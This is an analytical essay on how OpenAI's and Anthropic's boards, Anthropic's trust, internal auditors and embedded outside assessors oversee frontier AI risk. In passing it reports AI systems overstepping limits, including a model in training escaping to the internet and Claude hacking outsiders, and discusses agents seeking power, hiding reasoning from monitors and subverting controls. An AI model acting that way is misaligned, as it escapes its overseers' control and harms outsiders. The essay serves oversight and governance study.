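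On 7 August OpenAI determined that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. It then announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that it was treating Astra as Critical, and began releasing the model within days.

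The Preparedness Framework was of little help with this decision because it did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need. OpenAI had left that for an update it promised to make before any model reached Critical, but it designated Astra as Critical without making the update. Not For Private Gain describes OpenAI's safeguards as improvised. They may have been good, but the committee had no published standard to measure them against, so assessing them would have depended even more than usual on technical judgement. Kolter was the committee's only clear expert at the time, as Christiano joined about a week after the release began.

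Nothing public shows whether the committee approved Astra's release, attached conditions to it or asked for a delay, or what role, if any, it played in the training pauses. Сизов reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and that OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety.

On 20 September a model in training exploited a flaw in the network's configuration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says in general terms that the company holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It is unknown whether the committee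 demanded the decision, agreed to it or only heard about it, so it would be wrong to credit the committee with the decision or to conclude that it had no part in it.

Both incidents happened before release, one in an evaluation and the other in training. The committee's authority covers development, but its known routine centers on launches. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, so it is unclear which ones the committee will see.

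Some decisions must be made faster than any committee can act. OpenAI's teams should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and a new system can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. The directors can only judge in advance whether the rules are sound and check afterwards whether people followed them. OpenAI is also introducing safety cases for training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines in which the company calls them "an aspirational north star". If the committee receives these safety cases, it will have more to read and harder arguments to assess.

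### Relying on one expert

Until Christiano arrived, the committee relied heavily on Kolter, a part-time director who was its chair, its only machine learning researcher and its only member without a seat on the company's board.

If he had wrongly accepted the testers' attacks in a safeguard test as strong enough, Seligman would have had no basis for disagreeing. Nakasone might have had one if the error concerned how real attackers behave. Otherwise the committee would have approved the release, and the agreement of four directors would have given the decision more authority in public, even though only one of them had assessed the evidence.

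The lay members could still have asked whether the advisory group was unanimous and what would happen if the safeguard failed, and they could have disagreed with Kolter about how much risk to accept. Asking an expert to explain a conclusion in ordinary language can sometimes expose a weak step in the reasoning, though a fluent expert can make a weak step sound convincing.

If Kolter had fallen ill or resigned, the other three would still have received information through their seats on the company's board, but none of them was clearly able to assess it. None could have replaced him as chair without leaving that board, because the memorandum bars company directors from the post. The memorandum also does not provide for a deputy.

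Christiano's appointment solves part of this problem. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, not a director, so he could chair the committee. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a condition that gave the foundation a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, do not serve on the company's board. Christiano appears to satisfy this condition.

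A second expert can also catch the first one's mistakes, though how often depends on whether they make the same ones. Suppose, as an illustration, that each would miss a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. Both would miss it 4% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and 12% of the time if the mistakes had a correlation of 0.5. Some correlation is likely, because Kolter and Christiano come from the same research field and presumably read the same briefings. If management leaves something out of those briefings, two experts may miss it as easily as one. An outside assessor with its own access to the models would be less likely to miss it.

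When the two experts disagree, the lay members at least learn that the question is open. They then have to decide whom to believe, and their three votes would be a majority on a committee of five. They could delay the release until the experts agreed on a further test that would resolve the disagreement, which requires patience more than technical skill.

Christiano also has a strong public view of the risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, describing these as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. He argues that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. If AI systems also take over AI research, progress could speed up so much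 that people have little time to correct the problem. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano has put a number on the danger, which may help the committee's lay members more than his technical skill does, because they can ask management for its own figure and why it differs. He described his appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, which weakens an objection management might raise, that he had made up his mind before he joined. He also wrote that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify. The committee's own work does not yet meet that standard, because so little of it is public.

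Neither expert appears to have staff. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although the foundation has hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This is an odd description, because the foundation's committee can halt a release. When the committee began in 2024, OpenAI said it would consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin, but it is not known whether the committee still has technical advisers.

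The foundation can fix this. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides if the two disagree. But those staff would still work for the company's management, so the committee would do better to hire its own if it wants an independent reading of the evidence.

### Experts with other jobs

Kolter and Christiano both have ties to the industry they oversee. When Kolter joined the board in August 2024, he was also chief expert at Bosch, a German engineering company, and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up. The Gray Swan post is more awkward because AI developers are natural customers for such a firm. OpenAI disclosed both posts in its announcement but did not say that he would recuse himself from any decisions. According to O'Brien, Kolter was close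 enough to OpenAI's founders to attend its launch party in 2015.

Christiano used to work for OpenAI and helped develop a training method that the company's models have relied on. He is also currently a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models for the government. According to a footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself "as a Senior Technical Advisor" from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

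This recusal seems to apply to his government work. It keeps him from testing OpenAI's models for the state while overseeing them for the foundation, and does not limit what he can do on the committee. But it also means the government can no longer use one of its experienced evaluators to test any company's models, so the expertise OpenAI's committee has gained is partly a loss to another overseer.

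Choosing committee members who know nothing about AI would not necessarily reduce conflicts of interest. Not For Private Gain lists commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the ten directors the foundation had before Christiano joined. Only one of the six, D'Angelo, was on the committee, which had four members at the time. His company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot platform, Poe.

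## Anthropic's safety and risk committee and the trust above it

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). When it filed, its board's safety and risk committee had two members. A Reuters story carried by KSL identified them as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

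Both men got their board seats from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic. Neither works for the company, so the committee has no company executives, unlike the first version of OpenAI's. The men are not machine learning researchers, whereas OpenAI's committee now has two. Anthropic therefore does not require committee members to have training in machine learning.

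### What the two members can do

According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the committee "helps oversee model safety and security". That could mean anything from reading summaries to stopping a launch. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. In contrast, OpenAI's committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's thresholds.

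Narasimhan and Liddell can presumably take an objection to the full board, which has authority over management. On a board of seven, they would need two more votes. The committee has only two members, so if one wants to delay a release and the other doesn't, neither has a majority and there is no third member to persuade.

The trust appointed Narasimhan in April, and in its announcement Anthropic praised his career "stewarding breakthrough science responsibly". He is a doctor who ran drug development at Novartis before he became its chief executive. Much of what he learned there applies to AI evaluations. A company that sees no liver failure among 300 patients still cannot rule out a rate of about one in a hundred, and the same arithmetic applies to a model that fails 300 attempts at a break-in. Drug companies also have to choose their main measure of success before a trial begins. A director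 used to this rule would ask whether an evaluator decided before or after seeing the results how to count runs in which the model cheated, and he could ask this without knowing how it cheated.

His medical training may help him assess biological threats too. He is probably better able than most AI researchers to judge whether a model's advice would make a difference in a real laboratory, although developing medicines is quite different from knowing how people make weapons.

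But a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug in a trial cannot do. A practice break-in is also only a stand-in for a real attack, whereas patients in a trial have the disease that the drug treats. Narasimhan's experience gives him little basis for judging how closely the practice resembles an attack. He is also used to a regulator whose own scientists examine the evidence and can refuse approval. No American regulator has to approve a new model before its release, so a mistake the committee misses may not be caught by anyone else.

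Narasimhan's knowledge of a neighbouring field also carries a risk, because he may not always notice where it stops, and Liddell will sensibly defer to him on scientific questions. An obvious outsider would be quicker to ask for help. The committee's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on whether it can hire a technical adviser without going through management. Two lay members with such an adviser might well do better than an expert who sees only what management sends.

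Sharma thinks boards should work out before a launch what a 90-day delay would cost. Liddell is well suited to that question because he was finance chief at Microsoft and at General Motors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. If spread evenly, the payments would be $11 billion to $16 billion every 90 days. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in June, before the listing, and it would still earn money from its existing models during a delay.

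So the company could afford to wait, even if the delay cost twice the estimate. A chief executive who opposed a delay would have to argue from competition or the share price instead, and a former finance chief can judge those arguments without help. Knowing the cost beforehand also prepares the committee to overrule management, because management would find it harder to frighten members with the figure.

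### How the trust elects directors

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders, and that the company created the trust to fill this gap.

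The trust holds a single share of special Class T stock. The share pays no dividends but generally gives the trust authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trust gained this authority in stages. In 2023 it had chosen one of five directors, and when Narasimhan joined, its directors became a majority of the seven. Its other directors were Liddell, Reed Hastings of Netflix and, it seems, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps.

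The majority had ended by 7 October. One of the trust's four seats was then vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), and Kreps was no longer a director. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, so the vacancy returned the deciding vote on an evenly split board to the person the board oversees.

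Under the new rules for a listed company, the trust elects three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, and Anthropic's seven co-founders control that vote through a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The trust nominates the seventh director, but HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that nobody can take or lose that seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

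Daniela Amodei, a founder and the president of Anthropic and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee, where she can help vet the trust's fourth director. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for this work but exempts a "controlled company". As KSL explains, Anthropic qualifies because the trust has so much power over the board.

This may not matter in ordinary years, but it could if the trustees concluded that the board was ignoring evidence of danger. They could replace three directors, but if the seventh director sided with the founders, the new directors would still lose by four votes to three. The trust could not remove the seventh director without the nominating committee's consent.

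Replacing directors is also the trust's only way to dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust could not remove him or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus. The trust may have considerable influence over directors because they know it can replace them, but replacing them would be a slow way to stop a launch planned for the following week.

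Critics used to complain that outsiders could not tell how strong Anthropic's trust was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, under terms that the company had not published. Anthropic has now filed the trust agreement with its prospectus, which addresses the secrecy more than the concern about the trust's power. By thezvi's reading, the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees join them.

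Outside investors can enforce the agreement in court only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case, Sharma reports. At the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, a tenth of the whole company would be worth $150 billion. The actual requirement is lower because some shares don't count, but very few investors could meet it. The others with a right to enforce the agreement are the trustees, the company and the founders' own holding company.

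### Who the trustees are

The trust has places for five trustees. Four were filled in October, as Kahn reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026):

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and joined the trust in July.
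- Christopher Stubbs is an astrophysicist at Harvard and joined in October.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine clearly fits national security, Bernanke public policy and Shah social enterprise. None of the listed trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety.

The lawyers who drafted the trust arrangement described its trustees as "a group of experts in AI and ethics" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. One early trustee was Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has since joined OpenAI's safety committee. Anthropic's trust has not obviously replaced him with someone of similar expertise.

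Stubbs comes closest. He was on one of the teams that discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Daniela Amodei praised him for following the data "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", and Shah cited his experience leading large scientific projects. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. According to Anthropic, he has recently written about how to keep research reproducible when an AI model can give different answers to the same question.

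Stubbs's old field is good training for part of the job. The discovery depended on exploding stars that looked fainter than expected, and the astronomers had to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as dust blocking the light. Observing more stars through the same dust would not have helped. Similarly, when testers fail to get a model's best performance, repeating the same weak test only makes the wrong answer look more precise. Stubbs should recognise this kind of error when someone describes it, but he would probably need an AI researcher to tell him where to look for it.

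The trustees advise Anthropic's leadership on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and effects on society. They receive the company's risk reports and, reportedly, regular safety briefings, so most of what they know about the models still comes from the people who build them. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for employees to report suspected breaches of its safety commitments. Such a channel would be especially valuable to lay trustees and directors if the reports went straight to them.

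The trust's authority rests mainly on its independence, so it was awkward when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had helped to lead California's working group on frontier models, and he probably knew more about AI policy than most of his fellow trustees. Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic while they serve, but they may still hope for a job there. There is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with the company. A rule that made trustees wait a year or two before joining management would reduce the concern.

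### The route of a risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary policy on catastrophic risk that it revised in February 2026. Each report describes how the company's models might cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it has and how much risk remains. These reports are the closest thing to a safety case that the board receives.

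Anthropic's staff write the report, drawing on the company's evaluations. Before each model release, for instance, its Frontier Red Team analyses capabilities that could help cyberattackers. Reviewers, some from outside the company, then comment on the report. The trust can reportedly request an external review and approve the choice of reviewer.

This may be the trustees' most useful right. They don't have to understand a report to decide that somebody else should check it, and management will find it harder to pick a lenient reviewer if the trustees have to agree. External reviewers can also accept a report's conclusion while questioning how it was reached. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that METR questioned the methodology of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. The right only helps if the trustees use it, and they may not know which reports to doubt. With a standing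 request for external review of every report, they wouldn't have to choose.

Next, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also part of management, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can go ahead. The board and the trust receive the report. Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom* adds that both bodies receive the reviewers' feedback after the two executives approve the report. The outlet is a weak source for the order of these steps, but its account is consistent with Anthropic's earlier policy, under which the two executives shared their decisions with the board and the trust.

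Both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report, not just be informed, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk other developers' models already pose.

| | Ordinary risk report | Report that relies heavily on the risk from other developers |
|---|---|---|
| External reviewers | Comment | Comment |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide | Decide |
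| Full board | Receives the report | Must approve |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives the report | Must approve |

Sharma's account of this process does not include a separate step for the safety and risk committee. The committee may well study the reports before the rest of the board does, but its influence would then depend on what it tells the other directors.

The exception is well chosen. Suppose five developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can treat the other four as unavoidable and call its own contribution small, but together they have added five points. Whether a company should go ahead because its rivals will do so anyway is largely a moral and political question, which a central banker or a health executive is as entitled to answer as an engineer. The trustees would need technical help with the factual question of how much risk the other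 models pose and how much Anthropic's would add.

Someone also has to decide whether a report relies "heavily" on this argument. If management decides, it can avoid the extra approvals by making the comparison with rivals a smaller part of the report. Sharma asks who ensures that Anthropic gets the required approvals before it proceeds, and how the company would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the trust. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could approve such a report twice, first as an executive and then as a director, so the trust's approval is more independent than the board's.

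The directors and trustees can object to an ordinary report only after management has made up its mind. This would be much less of a handicap if the report also noted any disagreement among the staff and reviewers, and listed the conclusions that would change if a particular test turned out to be too weak. The directors and trustees could ask for both additions. Neither requires the reader to know machine learning, and management would struggle to explain why it had refused.

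The trust's right to approve some reports also comes from a voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers what Anthropic considers best practice. A separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers the company's legal duties, including those under California's law on frontier models. Because the trust's approval right is in a policy, it is easier to take away than a right in the company's charter.

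### Good governance or AI safety

According to thezvi, the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The description also fits the committee, whose members have run large organisations and dealt with governments. They would probably notice if a chief executive misled them about whether a review had taken place, an ability that would have been very useful on OpenAI's board in 2023.

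They are less well prepared for a dispute about why a model did something. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from the letter. A lay member could have asked what evidence would distinguish a badly configured test from a model with bad aims, but only someone who knew how such tests work and what the model had been trained to do could have judged the answer. Dario Amodei is probably the most knowledgeable person on Anthropic's board, so its independent directors, like OpenAI's in 2023, would have to ask management for an expert opinion on management's own claim.

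There is a serious case for choosing trustees for their character and judgement rather than their technical expertise. Trustees mostly appoint directors and decide how much risk is acceptable, and a doctorate in machine learning helps little with either. They can hire technical advisers, but they must themselves be willing to upset a chief executive. Experts in AI safety are also likely to have worked for a developer, or to hope to. Frazier called the trust "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help to preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

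Relying on the trustees' character is a risk that recurs with every new appointment. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so a trust that began with strong members could slowly fill up with agreeable ones. The scholar Fried argued similarly about OpenAI in Fortune (2026), saying that a governance arrangement has to work over decades and that people should not judge it by its current members.

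Trustees also need more than good character to decide whom to appoint. Those who can't assess technical skill will tend to choose people who are eminent in fields the trustees know, and the safety and risk committee looks as if it was chosen this way. The trustees may have deliberately sought experience of regulated industries. Still, the argument for relying on general judgement is much stronger for the trust, which rarely sees the evidence and can ask for an outside review, than for the board's only committee on safety.

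Outsiders have little evidence of how either body behaves under pressure. Kolter has testified that OpenAI's committee formally asked for two delays, but there seems to be no comparable public account of Anthropic's committee objecting to a release, or of the trust refusing to approve a risk report. Anthropic (2026) has begun to publish an annual report on its public benefit mission that ends with a commentary from the trust. The trustees could use that commentary to report how often they asked for an external review and what happened next, without revealing anything about a model.

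The trustees also had two vacancies to fill in October, one on the trust and one among their seats on the board. An AI safety researcher would be useful in either, but probably more useful on the board, where the new director could join Narasimhan and Liddell on the committee and cast the deciding vote when they disagree.

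## Internal audit teams and outside assessors at AI developers

A committee whose members can't evaluate the technical evidence can rely on experts who can. AI developers already employ or invite many such experts, and whom they report to matters most. If they report to management, the committee hears only what management passes on, whereas reporting directly to the committee prevents management from softening the findings first. Experts who report to the public put pressure on both management and the committee, but they usually have to leave out some evidence because companies don't let outsiders publish their secrets.

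### Internal audit

An internal audit team is made up of employees who check whether management's controls work. They report to the board, usually through its audit committee in large companies, rather than to the executives they check. The committee usually has a say in hiring and dismissing the head of the team, so a manager can't easily punish an auditor for an unfavorable report.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that internal auditors could find weaknesses in risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and give employees somewhere to take their concerns. No frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit team, and Schuett pointed out that the first to set one up would get most of the good publicity. The White House accord now calls for each signatory to have an internal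 team that checks the company's monitoring, which is close to what he proposed.

Lay members can use much of what auditors find, because it is often plain fact. Suppose a company's policy requires 300 attempts at a break-in exercise before anyone can claim that a model fails it. An auditor can check the logs and find that the testers made only 120, or that they threw out 15 runs without recording why. An auditor could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2022, when Altman told them that reviewers had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner had to ask for the paperwork to learn that they had approved only one.

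Auditors could also check whether incidents reach the committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, but an auditor could compare the company's incident log with the committee's papers and tell the members how many incidents they had not heard about.

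Internal audit is much better at checking whether testers followed a procedure than at judging whether the procedure is any good. If the policy asked for ten attempts, an auditor would confirm that the testers had made ten, and the committee would get a clean report on a nearly worthless test. To do better, the audit team needs people with enough technical knowledge to criticise the tests, but the company will want those same people to run them.

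Schuett left open how a developer should set up such a team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) addresses this, including whether the auditors should come from inside or outside the company. Sharing secrets with employees carries less risk of a leak, but their careers depend on the company. A yearly audit could miss several model releases, while constant audits would slow the engineers down.

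### What OpenAI's four assessors examine

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, as it explains in *strengthening safety with external testing*. But outside evaluators generally saw little of the company's internal information. In September 2026 Altman promised them "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November the company announced the first embedded assessments, in which outside researchers work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

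| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to find and fix problems in training | Some findings as the work goes on |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including anything its monitors missed | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
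| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | A report on released models only, after OpenAI's redactions |

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the committee shouldn't count it as an independent check.

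METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The two organizations have only a preliminary agreement on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce is checking the tests that management's briefings rely on, so its work should be especially useful to a lay committee. Its staff can read safety case documents, many transcripts and the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers).

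Apollo has the most ambitious task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it, or those of its successors. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not draw it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
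- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

The claims depend on one another. If OpenAI could not detect the reasoning, clean results from tests and internal use would be much weaker evidence, because a model might have planned something that nobody noticed.

As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is unfortunate for the committee because its lay members could act on a finding that management had skipped a required review, but they will need help to understand the implications of a training run that rewarded the wrong behaviour.

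### Whom the assessors can talk to

OpenAI has considerable control over the assessors' work. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Apollo's researchers can discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though they can suggest whom to authorise, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms confirm most of the article's facts.

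Apollo's researchers have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but isn't on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). OpenAI's history supports her point. One of its directors learned about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 from a hallway conversation, and an approved list makes such conversations less likely.

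Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed think the company is retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The three have an obvious grievance. OpenAI apparently dismissed them over how they shared information during a collaboration with outsiders, and whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

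OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and can ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This is a fair defence of a pilot, and the access does go well beyond ordinary testing before release. But it doesn't justify calling the access employee-like, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

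### Disputes, redactions and the committee

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how disagreements about access or redactions can reach OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the committee. If that doesn't work, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including results on unreleased models that the public will never see. It is less clear whether the other three assessors will give the committee their full findings, and it would do well to insist on them.

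Transluce was due to start in early December, so its six weeks should end in mid-January. OpenAI's committee may therefore have Transluce's findings in time for its first review under the accord, due by 31 January, but Apollo's four months will run well past that date.

Redactions matter less to a committee that sees the full report, but they limit what outsiders can check. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

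These lists may be the most useful pages for a lay member. Someone with no training in machine learning can see that management refused three requests, and can ask the assessor what it was unable to find out as a result.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Delaying publication makes sense if the finding would help an attacker, but it is no reason to keep the finding from the committee, which might want to stop a release in the meantime.

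Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report that included non-public information only if the companies had approved it. A director who read only the public report would have seen less than management had, and might not have known to ask for the private one.

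### Apollo's complaint

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen replied that assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused.

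The two accounts may not conflict much. The reinforcement learning run in question could be enormous and still be only one part of one model's training. Records from that run would help Apollo judge whether training rewarded subversion, but would provide little evidence about whether models later attempted it while employees were using them. According to Infobae, Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo "will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion".

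That would be an honest result, but management could easily present it as reassuring by pointing out that an independent team had spent four months inside the company and found no subversion. A lay member can guard against this by asking which of its four claims Apollo was able to test. The committee could also settle the dispute itself by telling management that it will not approve the next model until Apollo has seen the records of internal use. It is not publicly known whether Apollo has taken the matter to the committee.

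### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much more open. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

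UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of outside evaluator. METR has the most freedom and is the only evaluator at the top level. Evaluators at the middle level get less information than METR but can publish without Anthropic's permission. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. An outside review of an Anthropic model could come from any of these levels, so a director should ask which one before relying on it. For a SecureBio review, it would be especially important to know whether Anthropic had blocked publication of any findings.

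Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look slightly stronger than it is, because Anthropic can presumably end its agreement with METR, whereas a bank cannot remove its inspectors. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes another objection, from Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab."

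Some arithmetic supports Krell. Suppose a model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, an evaluator would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen transcripts. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours of reading, or about five months of full-time work for six people. Evaluators can save time by searching for suspicious runs or having AI models read the transcripts, but then the result depends on how good the search or the models are.

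Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, with six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A committee that relied on the investigators' report would have been deferring to experts who had partly deferred to AI.

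### Acting on a review of a risk report

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions that METR reviewed the company's risk reports several times in the year before METR received this access. In at least one review, METR questioned Anthropic's methodology but accepted its conclusion. A busy director could easily take such a review as an endorsement and not follow up on the criticism.

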